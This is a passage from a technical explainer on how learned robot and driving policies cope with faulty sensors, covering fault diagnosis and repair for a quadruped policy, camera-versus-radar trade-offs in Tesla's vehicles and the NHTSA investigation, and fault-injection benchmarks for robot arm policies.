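But URMA is only partly permutation-invariant. The gyroscope's readings, the direction of gravity and the commanded speed enter in fixed positions, and swapping two of them would cause the same problem as in an ordinary network. The policy also depends on correct joint descriptions. When Bohlinger and colleagues shuffled them, a four-legged Unitree A1 could stand still but fell after one or two steps, and a humanoid fell almost immediately. The shuffle also misdirected the motor commands, so it was a harsher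 test than swapping sensor cables alone.

The weight w depends only on the description, so a faulty joint sensor keeps the weight it had when it worked. URMA has other protection, because Bohlinger and colleagues added noise to its readings during training and randomly set some to zero. In simulation, it handled the loss of all foot readings better than two policies that fit different robots into one network in more conventional ways.

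Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026), in *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, tested URMA with wrong sensor readings. They simulated a four-legged Unitree Go2 with a commanded speed of 0.5 m/s and did not change the policy's weights. The robot walked properly in all 16 episodes without faults, noise or pushes, but in none of the 16 episodes where the gyroscope's measurement of turning had a bias of 0.3 radians per second (about 17 degrees per second).

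The gyroscope enters URMA in a fixed position, so its failure does not test the order-invariant part of the policy. Another of the faults, an error of 0.3 radians in the angle of the rear left thigh, does test it, because that angle enters through the sum over the joints. With this error, the robot walked in only 3 of 16 episodes. Accepting the joints in any order evidently did not protect the policy from a wrong angle in one of them.

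### Diagnosing and repairing the frozen policy

Ziegler and colleagues then added a program that finds the faulty sensor and corrects its reading before URMA receives it. The program needs only the policy's inputs and outputs, so an engineer could use it with a policy whose weights a supplier keeps secret. It works in four steps:

1. Before use, the researchers fit a simpler model to the policy's behaviour. The model predicts the 12 joint commands as a repeating gait plus a correction. The correction is a sum of contributions from 57 inputs, so each input's share is known.
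2. From healthy walking, the program records the normal correction and normal contributions in each of 20 phases of the gait cycle.
3. In use, it flags any joint whose correction differs from the normal value for that phase by more than two standard deviations. It then adds up how far each sensor pushed the flagged corrections in the abnormal direction, and selects the sensor with the highest total.
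4. It repairs that sensor's reading. If the reading normally varies a lot over the gait cycle, the program substitutes the healthy average for the current phase. Otherwise, it estimates a constant bias and subtracts it. For foot contacts, it substitutes fixed values.

Suppose a knee's correction is normally 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the gyroscope and a joint sensor each contribute 0.01. If the correction rises to 0.08, with 0.06 from the gyroscope and 0.02 from the joint sensor, the program flags the knee. The gyroscope's contribution rises by 0.05 and the joint sensor's by 0.01, so the program identifies the gyroscope as the faulty sensor.

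The bias estimate changes by 1% of the remaining difference at each step. At 50 steps a second, it reaches 63% of a constant bias after two seconds and 95% after six. A robot that was turning steadily would produce the same difference, so the program would gradually subtract the real turn as well.

The main test covered 20 faults, with and without a sideways push, in 640 episodes of 20 seconds each. The robot counted as walking only if it completed the episode and kept its average speed close to the commanded speed.

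| Method | Episodes with walking | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 259 (40%) | 373 |
| Diagnosis and repair during the episode | 382 (60%) | 419 |
| Diagnosis from earlier episodes, then repair | 429 (67%) | 467 |
| Repair with the faulty sensor known | 451 (70%) | 494 |

Diagnosis from earlier episodes recovered most of what a perfect diagnosis would have. It used 16 recordings of each fault and assumed that a fault was present. Diagnosis during the episode also had to detect the fault, and it raised an alarm in 454 of the 640 episodes. The earliest it could decide was 5.48 seconds into the episode, and 444 of the alarms came then. Every fault was present from the start, so these results do not show how long the program would take to detect a sensor that failed halfway through a walk.

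There were still 189 failures when the faulty sensor was known, but some of them may not have been due to the repair. In a related test that included pushes, the robot walked in only 78% of episodes even when nothing was faulty.

The program raised no false alarms in 64 fault-free episodes, although only 35 of these counted as walking because many included noise or pushes. It therefore seems able to tell a stumble from a broken sensor. But the episodes total only 21 minutes, and the 95% upper limit on the false alarm rate is 5.7% of episodes, or about ten false alarms an hour. The researchers also told the program whether the sensor readings were noisy, so it could use the right threshold.

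Comparisons with other diagnostic methods help explain why this one works. Choosing the sensor whose readings were most abnormal for the phase identified only 8 of 37 faults, and repairs based on that choice produced 248 walks, slightly fewer than no repair. This method probably did poorly because a robot's limp makes many healthy sensors read abnormally. A more flexible model, made of decision trees, predicted the policy's normal commands equally well but identified only five faults, so predicting healthy behaviour accurately was evidently not enough to locate a fault.

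A method that used the policy's internal gradients identified 33 faults, and the program identified 27. The Go2, however, walked in 429 episodes after repairs guided by the program and 408 after repairs guided by the gradient method. The gradient method did better on two other four-legged robots, which walked in 602 of 704 episodes with its repairs, 570 with the program's and 359 without repair.

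The size of the improvement on the Go2 is less certain. Ziegler and colleagues had selected some of the faults because an early version of their method did well on them. On those faults, the robot walked in 76% of episodes, up from 32%, while on the others it walked in 60%, up from 47%. The smaller gain is a better guide to new faults. All the tests were simulations of one policy, and each diagnosis dealt with one faulty sensor.

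The program also relies on the front left foot's contact sensor. It resets its gait clock whenever that sensor detects the ground, so a fault there can make it compare readings with the wrong phase of the gait. With three such faults, the robot walked in 71 of 96 episodes with repair and 76 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Combining the two

No published experiment appears to have tested a permutation-invariant policy and a fault-detection system separately on the same faults. The URMA study comes closest, but it measures the effect of adding repair to a partly invariant policy. The two approaches protect against different problems, so an engineer could reasonably use both.

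A repair step does not have to spoil the invariance. Let g be a program that corrects the readings before the policy f receives them. If g is permutation-equivariant, so that g(x[s]) = g(x)[s], then

f(g(x[s])) = f(g(x)[s]) = f(g(x)),

and the whole system still ignores the order of its inputs. Limiting every channel to the same range is a simple example. If the three-channel policy's readings could not exceed 1, the gyroscope's spike to 50 would produce 16 N instead of 506 N. This works only if the channels have a common scale, because the pole can really turn faster than 1 radian per second.

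If several sensors measure the same quantity, the system could combine their readings before attention combines the different quantities. It could use the median or a smoother rule such as the Soft Medoid from *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020), a weighted average that gives less weight to readings far from the others. The Soft Medoid's breakdown point approaches one half, like the median's. The system would need labels showing which sensors measure the same quantity, but the order of the sensors would not matter.

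When there are no duplicates, a detector can remove the faulty channel from the list, since AttentionNeuron accepts any number of channels. In the cart-pole version, however, removing a channel has the same effect on the sum as setting it to zero, so the three-channel policy would push with 5 N either way. The policy would still need training with missing channels to learn a better response.

*Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for combining a detector with such training. It tests networks that estimate a hard-to-measure quantity, such as a tyre's temperature, from other sensors. The tests use nine datasets and ten kinds of fault, with one faulty channel at a time. The table gives a transformer's average error with faults as a multiple of its error without them.

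| Transformer | Error with faults |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.72 |
| Trained with randomly missing sensors | 1.48 |
| Trained with randomly missing sensors, faulty channel known and replaced by its average | 1.03 |

Training with missing sensors was less useful on its own than the first two rows suggest. It made the transformer less accurate with healthy sensors and left its absolute error with faults about 10% higher than the ordinary transformer's. The training almost eliminated the damage only when combined with a detector, and the test assumed that the detector never made a mistake. The transformer's attention compares moments in time, not channels, so the figures don't measure how well AttentionNeuron would do.

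*Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* reports a similar result with a simulated robot. The robot's networks had trained with readings randomly hidden, but this did not prepare them for a wrong reading. When the researchers shifted one sensor's reading, as a hard impact might, the robot could not move. It recovered only when the networks kept learning.

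A detector and an invariant policy can also work against each other. Residual checks depend on knowing which channel is which. If a technician crosses the sine and cosine cables, the invariant policy adapts after a few readings, but the readings violate the pole's equations, so the detector may remove two healthy channels that the policy was using correctly.

To avoid this, the detector could first check whether swapping two of its own labels makes the residuals disappear. Five channels have 10 such swaps, and the 28 readings of the simulated walking robot have 378, so a computer could try them all quickly. If a swap works, the detector corrects its labels and leaves the policy alone. An upside-down gyroscope could still look like a swap, so the engineer would need another measurement, such as turning the pole by hand in a known direction.

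## Whether more sensors make a learned driver safer

Makers of automated cars disagree about how many types of sensor a car needs. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, combines cameras with radar and lidar. Tesla began removing radar in 2021 and now relies on cameras alone for Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver is supposed to watch the road. How many types a car needs depends on whether different sensors fail at different times, and on whether the driving software can identify which one is reliable.

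### The case for different types of sensor

Low sun or fog can hide a car from a camera. Radar's radio waves pass through fog and don't depend on daylight. Radar also measures distance and closing speed directly, but its picture is coarse. Lidar measures shapes precisely in the dark but loses range in fog. A car with all three will often have at least one that still works. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, Tesla's camera-only approach is controversial because a single type of sensor lacks this redundancy.

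Some of the support for radar comes from inside Tesla. Its engineers reportedly warned chief executive Elon Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes, according to *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) from Electrek, a news site openly critical of Tesla. Musk overruled them, but he conceded in private messages to the site's editor that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". He objected that no such radar existed at the time.

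### The case for cameras alone

Musk has argued publicly that extra sensors create conflicts. In August 2025 he wrote, "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention" (quoted in Electrek, 2025). He asked which sensor should take precedence when their readings conflict, and argued that the ambiguity increases risk. In the private messages, he wrote that cameras had become so good that radar "actually reduces signal/noise". That is plausible for ordinary car radar, which measures height poorly, so an overhead bridge can look like a stopped vehicle.

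Musk has since dismissed high-resolution radar too. Tesla developed it for some Model S and X cars but turned it off because it "just can't compare to passive optical", according to a quote from Musk on the enthusiast site TeslaMagz. He also says lidar has trouble detecting black tyres at night because they reflect little light.

Tesla also reasons that roads are designed for people, who drive by sight (Electrek, 2022). Human drivers show that vision can be enough, but they also crash in fog and low sun. Cameras are cheaper than lidar, so a camera-only car could spread faster. Serving the American ride-hailing market, with over 3.6 billion trips a year, would take millions of vehicles, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. Faster adoption would improve safety only if the car drove better than the people it replaced.

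Musk's side can also argue that adding sensors exposes a learned driver to more unfamiliar readings. If each sensor is faulty 0.1% of the time, a car with 10 sensors has at least one fault about 1% of the time, and a car with 30 about 3% of the time. Software trained only on working sensors would therefore receive unfamiliar readings about three times as often in the car with 30.

Musk's example was wrong, however. Waymo was already testing driverless cars on freeways, with employees as passengers, when he wrote that sensor conflicts are why its cars cannot drive on highways.

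### When a camera and a radar disagree

Suppose a car has stopped 60 m ahead. The camera puts it at 58 m, and its typical error σ_c is 2 m. The radar has a typical error σ_r of only 0.2 m, but it has picked up a metal sign behind the car and reports 90 m. A standard way to combine the two distances is to weight each by the inverse of its squared error:

d = (d_c/σ_c² + d_r/σ_r²) / (1/σ_c² + 1/σ_r²) = (58/4 + 90/0.04) / (1/4 + 1/0.04) = 89.7 m.

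The combined estimate is wrong by almost 30 m, while the camera alone is wrong by 2 m. But when both sensors work, adding the radar cuts the typical error from 2 m to 0.2 m.

The software could detect this problem because the two distances normally differ by about 2 m, and here they differ by 32 m. Even if the software can't identify which sensor is wrong, the car can slow down, check a third sensor or use the shorter distance. A car that relies on one camera has no second measurement to reveal the error when glare makes it miss the vehicle ahead.

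Similar trade-offs arise when each sensor only reports whether there is an obstacle. Suppose the camera misses 1 in 1,000 stopped vehicles and raises a false alarm every 10,000 km, while the radar misses 1 in 100 and raises a false alarm every 100 km. If their errors are independent, the results are as follows:

| Rule | Vehicles missed | False braking |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1 in 1,000 | Every 10,000 km |
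| Brake if either sensor reports a vehicle | 1 in 100,000 | Every 99 km |
| Brake only if both report a vehicle | 1 in 91 | Almost never |

Musk's objection applies to both ways of combining camera and radar. One makes the car brake repeatedly for no reason, and the other misses 11 times as many vehicles as the camera alone. But neither rule adjusts for conditions. Better software would rely more on radar in fog and more on the camera near a bridge.

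A learned driver has to be trained to choose among its inputs. In the surprise-detection experiments in the CARLA simulator, faulty inputs often ruined an ordinary agent's driving, which supports Musk's claim that extra sensors can confuse a driver. The agent that could ignore surprising inputs did better, which suggests that software can reduce the confusion without removing the sensors. The experiments measured the benefit of choosing among inputs, so they do not show how much a radar would add to a camera-only car.

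The right balance also depends on how dangerous false braking is. In July 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That suggests some false braking is acceptable if it means the car misses fewer obstacles, though probably not once every 99 km.

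### How a common cause cancels the benefit

The figure of 1 in 100,000 came from multiplying the two miss rates, which is correct only if the sensors miss vehicles independently. Let p_A(c) and p_B(c) be the miss rates of sensors A and B in condition c, such as fog. If their misses are independent within each condition, then over all conditions

P(both miss) = mean(p_A) × mean(p_B) + Cov(p_A, p_B).

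The covariance, Cov, is positive when both sensors tend to do badly in the same conditions.

Suppose 1% of encounters with stopped vehicles happen in fog or glare, and a camera misses 5% of vehicles in those conditions and 0.05% in clear conditions. Overall, it misses about 1 in 1,000. The table shows the effect of adding a second sensor.

| Second sensor | Misses in clear / bad conditions | Both miss, if independent | Both actually miss |
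|---|---|---|---|
| Another camera | 0.05% / 5% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Radar unaffected by the conditions | 1% / 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Radar that ices over in the same weather | 0.5% / 50% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 4,000 |

For the second camera, the calculation is

0.01 × 0.05² + 0.99 × 0.0005² ≈ 0.000025.

Nearly all of this comes from the 1% of encounters in bad conditions. The radar, which those conditions don't affect, misses ten times as many vehicles as the second camera, but it works better with the first camera because the two sensors' misses are unrelated. Adding cameras can still help by covering more directions, as it did for the drone, but it doesn't make it easier to see through fog.

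Both radars miss 1 in 100 vehicles overall, but one ices over in the weather that also affects the camera. As a result, that radar and the camera together miss 25 times as many vehicles as the other radar and the camera. Ice had a similar effect on the three airspeed probes of Air France flight 447.

Shared software can be a common cause of failure too. Suppose one neural network interprets both the camera and the unaffected radar, and fails to recognise 1 in 10,000 vehicles however good the readings are. Including the sensors' own misses, the car then misses about 1 in 9,000. A third independent sensor that misses 1 in 100 vehicles would improve this only to about 1 in 10,000. Fixing the network would then prevent far more misses than adding a fourth sensor.

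### What changed when Tesla removed its radar

Tesla stopped putting radar in new Model 3 and Model Y cars in 2021 and in new Model S and Model X cars in 2022. It also began disabling the radar in cars already on the road, according to a press report that Electrek quotes. Tesla's *2021+ Model X Service Manual* now lists the radar heater as non-functional.

In October 2022, Tesla also began dropping the 12 ultrasonic sensors from its bumpers, starting with the Model 3 and Model Y. These sensors measure the distance to nearby objects and mainly help with parking (IoT World Today, *Tesla Removes Ultrasonic Sensors From Autopilot*).

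Tesla's removals of radar and ultrasonic sensors were both format changes for the driving software, which lost input channels while the cameras kept working. Tesla knew about the changes in advance and could retrain its networks, which an owner with a broken radar cannot do. Even so, Tesla limited Autosteer to 75 mph in cars without radar until May 2022, and some features were temporarily unavailable in the first cars without ultrasonic sensors.

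The removals also reduced redundancy. Cameras can estimate the distance to a car ahead, and radar measures it separately. A difference between the two can expose a failing camera. Without radar, the software has to determine from the camera images whether those images are reliable. Comparing images from cameras that face the same way can reveal a dirty lens, but low sun or fog is likely to affect them all.

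The evidence on safety is mixed. Thubron's *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles* reports Tesla's claim that Model 3 and Model Y cars without radar maintained or improved their active-safety ratings. Such ratings come mainly from staged tests in good visibility, so they provide little information about safety in fog or glare. The press report that Electrek quotes, based on interviews with former employees, safety officials and others, describes an increase in crashes and near misses after Tesla removed radar. But interviews can't separate the effect of removing radar from the effects of other changes, such as the growing number of Teslas on the road.

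### The federal investigation

NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's FSD can recognise when its cameras are no longer reliable. It opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles...*, a Reuters report carried by KSL.

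NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that opened the analysis, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes. One person was injured, and another died in a crash on 28 November 2023. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

When Tesla began moving to cameras alone, it introduced a degradation detection system, which is supposed to warn the driver when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. The agency also found crashes in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

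A driver going 30 m/s (108 km/h) who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7.5 m/s² needs 105 m to stop. To avoid hitting a stationary obstacle, the driver needs an alert at least 3.5 seconds before the car would reach it. If the alert came one second before impact, the driver would hit the obstacle before braking.

Tesla began developing an update to the program on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025 the company announced a "direct photon-counting" method that it said eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. When NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation in March 2026, it did not know when the update had been deployed or in which cars.

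The nine crashes are evidence that the warnings can fail, but they do not show how often. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, and its summary gives no crash rate per mile in poor visibility. The case does not directly concern the removal of radar, because NHTSA alleges a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver, which Tesla could conceivably fix in software.

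Radar might have helped in the crashes where the cameras lost track of the vehicle ahead. The benefit would depend on the radar's design, because ordinary car radars often filter out stationary objects so that the car doesn't brake for bridges and signs.

### The "Radar Saves Us" document

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla that July, contains 24 requests. One is for the messages, test records and safety assessments behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had submitted during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

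Electrek infers from the title that the document "almost certainly" contains Tesla's own analysis showing that radar catches things cameras miss, but it acknowledges that it does not know the contents. The title would also fit a memo by someone on the losing side of an internal debate, which would be much weaker evidence than test results.

NHTSA also asks how far away the system can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and requests any tests in poor visibility from before and after the 2021 change. It asks how efforts to reduce false braking affected the number of real hazards the system missed. Comparable results for cars with and without radar, if Tesla has them, would test Musk's claim far more directly than nine crashes can.

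NHTSA is also examining how well Tesla prepares drivers to take over. The agency asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asks whether posts such as Tesla's "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" imply more capability than the system has. A driver who believes that post may pay less attention in the conditions where the cameras are most likely to fail.

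Tesla's answers to NHTSA were due on 12 August, but the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the one about the document "Radar Saves Us". By early December 2026, NHTSA had apparently neither sought a recall nor closed the case, and that answer did not appear to be public.

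## What fault-injection tests measure

In a fault-injection test, researchers deliberately corrupt a sensor's readings, run the machine with and without the fault, and compare the results. This lets them measure how often a fault leads to failure. The nine crashes in NHTSA's Tesla investigation don't show how often fog or glare causes the software to fail, because the agency's summary leaves out the drives that went well. Fault-injection results depend heavily on which faults the researchers choose, when the faults begin and what counts as a failure.

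### Building a test

*EAST* (2026), a method for testing robots in simulation, defines an injected fault as

y′ = ω(y, θ),

where y is the normal signal, ω is the kind of fault, θ is its settings and y′ is the corrupted signal. For the position bias in the pole example, ω adds a constant and θ is 0.3 m, so a reading of 0.2 m becomes 0.5 m. The test also specifies the random seeds, the starting numbers for a simulator's random events, so that other researchers can repeat it.

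Possenti and colleagues have released a toolkit with 94 ready-made fault routines: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Faults can come in bursts and at four levels of severity. Several levels are useful because every policy may pass a very mild test and fail a very harsh one. The toolkit also labels every frame with its fault, so researchers can use the data to score a fault detector.

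Some of the test faults should be absent from training, since a policy may otherwise do well only because it was trained on them. Windmann and colleagues therefore let designers inject one list of fault types during training and score the policy only on a separate list.

The same fault can be harmless or dangerous depending on when it occurs. In *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025), a simulated car tolerated a delayed accelerator-pedal signal during the first two minutes of a drive. Between 175 and 375 seconds, the same delay caused engine-speed errors that violated the car's safety requirements.

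In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in a simulated robot arm with one camera on its wrist and another facing the scene. They tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T. π0.5 never succeeded when the wrist camera froze at the start of a task, but it succeeded 69.3% of the time when the camera froze after the gripper had closed.

How long a fault lasts also affects the result. For the first second after the wrist camera froze, both models moved in almost the same directions as they did with a working camera. Between 2.5 and 4 seconds after the freeze, their movements were almost unrelated to the normal ones. A test with one-second freezes could easily miss this change.

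A fault-injection test should keep everything except the fault the same. The usual method is to run each case twice, once with the fault and once without, using the same starting state, random seed and actions up to the moment of the fault. A simulator may not repeat itself exactly, so the test also needs checks in which the same case is run twice with nothing changed. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) reports 293 such checks. The second run matched the first exactly in 283 of them, and every instruction had the same outcome in 290.

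### One change in the middle of a task

*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, September 2026) used paired runs to test fourteen robot policies on 8,000 cases each. The policies control simulated arms that move objects. Eight are vision-language-action models, and five are world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. The last combines both approaches.

In the first run of each pair, the policy works undisturbed. In the second, the simulator replays the same actions until the gripper comes within 18 cm of a chosen object, then makes one lasting change and lets the policy continue. There are eight kinds of change, with 1,000 cases each:

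- The object to pick up moves.
- The place to put it moves.
- The camera shifts.
- The images become noisy and partly blocked.
- The lighting changes.
- The colours of the scene change.
- Five irrelevant objects appear.
- An obstacle appears in the arm's path.

The camera shift is a change in sensor format, and the noisy images are a sensor fault. The other six changes alter the world while the sensors keep working.

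The table gives success rates over all 8,000 cases and the loss from each of the two sensor problems, in percentage points.

| Policy | Success without change | Success with change | Points lost | Share of successes lost | Loss from camera shift | Loss from sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 26.1% | 15.0% | 11.0 | 56.1% | 14.7 | 18.5 |
| MolmoAct2 | 80.3% | 66.9% | 13.4 | 20.8% | 17.9 | 20.6 |
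| π0.5 | 79.7% | 65.7% | 13.9 | 21.6% | 23.9 | 22.3 |
| HiMem-WAM | 73.0% | 57.7% | 15.3 | 26.6% | gain of 0.9 | 27.5 |
| Light-WAM | 54.8% | 37.3% | 17.5 | 37.9% | 3.0 | 40.4 |
| DM0.5 | 79.8% | 62.1% | 17.7 | 25.5% | 33.6 | 24.4 |
| Fast-WAM | 42.0% | 24.0% | 18.0 | 49.8% | 28.1 | 43.1 |
| Cosmos-Policy | 77.4% | 59.3% | 18.2 | 25.8% | 23.9 | 26.4 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 70.3% | 52.0% | 18.3 | 30.3% | 30.6 | 19.8 |
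| VLA-JEPA | 73.5% | 54.3% | 19.2 | 30.0% | 31.1 | 29.4 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 69.3% | 50.0% | 19.3 | 33.7% | 31.8 | 17.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 64.3% | 43.2% | 21.1 | 37.1% | 35.6 | 28.3 |
| X-VLA | 62.6% | 37.7% | 24.9 | 43.3% | 55.9 | 30.0 |
| DiT4DiT | 65.1% | 39.4% | 25.7 | 42.3% | 31.5 | 67.9 |

Every policy did worse after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 points, and failed 20.8% to 56.1% of the tasks it had completed without the change. In 3% to 12% of cases, the change never happened because the arm did not get close enough to the object. Zhang and colleagues still counted these cases, so the figures slightly understate the harm.

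SmolVLA has the smallest drop in percentage points but loses the largest share of its successes, because it had few successes to begin with. Without the change, it completed 2,086 of the 8,000 tasks. With the change, it failed 1,170 of those but completed 287 others, a net loss of 883 tasks, or 11.0 points. MolmoAct2 failed 1,336 of the 6,427 tasks it had completed and completed 264 others, a net loss of 13.4 points. A policy that never succeeds would have a drop of zero, so a drop is hard to interpret without the success rate before the change.

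The pairs also show whether a difference could be due to chance. If the change had not affected MolmoAct2, the run without the change would have been the successful one in about 800 of the 1,600 pairs with different outcomes, give or take 20. It was the successful one in 1,336, and the run with the change succeeded in the other 264. An unpaired test would need about twice as many runs to measure the drop in MolmoAct2's success rate as precisely.

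### How an average hides the worst case

Fast-WAM's average drop of 18.0 points is close to the middle of the table, but sensor noise in the images cut its success rate from 43.4% to 0.3%. The average doesn't show this because only 1,000 of the 8,000 cases involve sensor noise, and some other changes barely affected the policy.

Averaging just the two sensor problems gives losses of 13.3 to 49.7 points. This is far more than most policies lost to new lighting, colours or irrelevant objects, and similar to what they lost when the object or its destination moved. Even this narrower average can be misleading, because HiMem-WAM's loss of 13.3 points, the smallest, comes entirely from sensor noise.

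The settings of a fault can matter as much as its type. Zhang and colleagues tested each kind of change at two fixed settings, and π0.5's success rate differed by 35.6 points between the two camera-shift settings. The tasks also differed, so the shift may not explain the whole difference. Still, a test with only one setting could give a very different impression of the policy.

The size of the drop is also a poor guide to which settings to use on a robot. These policies may carry out several planned actions before they receive a new image. When X-VLA received a new image every two actions, the change lowered its success rate by 11.1 points, to 10.8%. When it received one every 16 actions, the rate fell by 21.1 points but only to 39.2%, because the policy was much better at the task to begin with. The change lowered success in all 18 such settings tested across four policies.

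### A camera that shifts before or during the task

A separate experiment compares shifting the camera before the task starts with shifting it partway through. It covers three policies and all 1,000 camera cases.

| Policy | No change | Shifted from the start | Shifted mid-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

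All three policies did better when the camera shifted mid-task than when it was shifted from the start, probably because the arm had already made progress with the normal view. In 106 cases, X-VLA succeeded with no shift and with a mid-task shift but failed with a shift from the start. In 74 of those failures, the gripper never came within 18 cm of the object.

When the camera shift was reduced to a quarter of its size, X-VLA's success rate rose to 36.0% with the shift present from the start and 51.7% with it introduced mid-task. X-VLA's near-total failure at the full shift therefore does not extend to every camera shift.

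The comparison is not quite fair, because a policy that starts with the shifted view takes a different path and spends longer with the new view. Pakdamansavoji addresses this with tasks that consist of five instructions in a row. Each case has three runs that are identical until one of the instructions begins. One run continues normally, another gets the change at that moment, and the third gets it once the arm is moving. The total loss then splits into two parts:

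mid-motion − normal = (from the start − normal) + (mid-motion − from the start).

Averaged over ten policies, the changed conditions lowered performance by 9.3 points, and encountering them mid-motion recovered 2.4 points, for a net drop of 6.9 points.

The benefit of a late start came from changes to what the robot saw, such as noise or a shifted camera. These changes lowered performance by 5.4 points less when they began mid-motion, while timing had no clear effect for changes to the objects or the robot. When the simulator returned the arm to its position at the start of the instruction and reset the policy's memory, the benefit disappeared for all ten policies. This supports the explanation that earlier progress helps. The study fixed its hypotheses before running these cases, which makes the result more convincing than a pattern noticed afterwards.

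A test that breaks a sensor halfway through one task measures the milder part of the problem, because a fault that is present from the start is harder to handle. If a camera gets knocked out of place overnight, the robot starts every task the next day in that harder condition. The harm also continues after the first task. Among cases where all three runs completed the affected instruction, the success rate on the next one was 85.5% with no sensor change, 78.0% with the change present from the start and 77.5% with the change made mid-motion.

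### Repairing the images

Zhang and colleagues also tried repairing noisy images before passing them to X-VLA, without retraining the policy. Their program fills in blocked areas from the surrounding pixels and smooths out noise. One version repairs every image, and the other repairs an image only if it looks damaged. The table gives success rates in 300 of the sensor-noise cases.

| Repair | Without added noise | With added noise | Gap |
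|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 40.7% | 26.0 points |
| Every image | 68.3% | 47.3% | 21.0 points |
| Only damaged images | 67.0% | 47.7% | 19.3 points |

The selective version raised the success rate with noise by 7.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 3.0 to 11.3. With it, X-VLA completed 33 tasks that it had failed without repair, but failed 12 that it had completed. The 0.3-point difference between the two versions could easily be due to chance, so the experiment does not show whether an engineer should repair every image or only the damaged ones.

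After repair, a gap of 19.3 points remained, nearly three quarters of the original. Filling in a blocked area makes the picture look more normal, but the filled-in part is only a guess at what was there. The repair program also checks specifically for noise and dark rectangles, so the result is weak evidence of how well repair would work with a frozen or shifted camera.

The selective version is a simple fault detector, so it can be scored on how often it flags noisy and undisturbed images. It flagged every set of images after the noise began and only 1.4% of the sets in undisturbed runs. Some of that 1.4% may have been correctly flagged, because some of the original tasks already contained corrupted images. Checking and repairing the images took about 49 milliseconds on average when there was noise.

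### Success and harm

Zhang and colleagues did not measure safety. A success rate cannot replace a safety measurement, because a robot that fails by standing still and one that fails by hitting the table both score zero.

Suh and colleagues measured both task completion and the robot's force and speed. They trained one version of π0.5 without information about the arm's own position, then blacked out or froze its wrist camera from the start. It completed none of its 150 tasks with a black image and only one with a frozen image. But it pressed on something with more than 100 N for at least a quarter of a second in 2% of the black-image runs and 30% of the frozen-image runs. A joint exceeded its speed limit in 21% of the black-image runs and 65% of the frozen-image runs.

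A repair that raises the success rate can also increase harm. Suh and colleagues replaced the black image from the scene camera with an average of the network's internal representations of normal images. The success rate of π0.5 rose from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the share of runs in which it disturbed other objects doubled, from 6.7% to 13.3%. They suggest that the policy moves less when the image is black, and that the replacement may lead it to act as if the camera were working.

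Crashes should be reported separately from other failures. In the drone tests in *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization*, losing one of two cameras mid-flight lowered the success rate by 13 points but raised the crash rate by only 6 points, to 15%. In the other additional failures, the drone didn't reach its goal but also didn't crash.

Policies also cause harm when their sensors work, so runs without injected faults need a safety score too. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked simulated robots against rules such as keeping contact forces below 200 N and not pushing other objects more than 5 mm. Fifteen policies succeeded more than 90% of the time, yet each broke at least one rule in 18 to 28% of its runs. The 5 mm limit is strict, and many of these violations would do no damage.

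To separate small violations from serious ones, Fan and colleagues also score how far a measurement x goes past its limit:

d = min(1, max(0, x − limit) / (severe level − limit)).

With a force limit of 200 N and a severe level of 400 N, a contact of 201 N scores 0.005, one of 300 N scores 0.5 and one of 500 N scores 1. A run gets the score of its worst violation, regardless of how long that violation lasts. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) instead adds up exposure over time, and gives the example of a robot that lifted a pot successfully while its arm passed through a dangerously hot area.

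A test should keep safety violations separate from task score, as Safety Gymnasium does. Merging the two into one number would be a mistake unless the researchers first decide how many completed tasks are worth one collision.

### What simulation leaves out

Zhang and colleagues list several limits of their test. Each change is abrupt and permanent, and usually happens just before the robot grasps an object. Their human check that every task remains possible after the change is also unfinished, so some failures may come from impossible tasks rather than from the policy.

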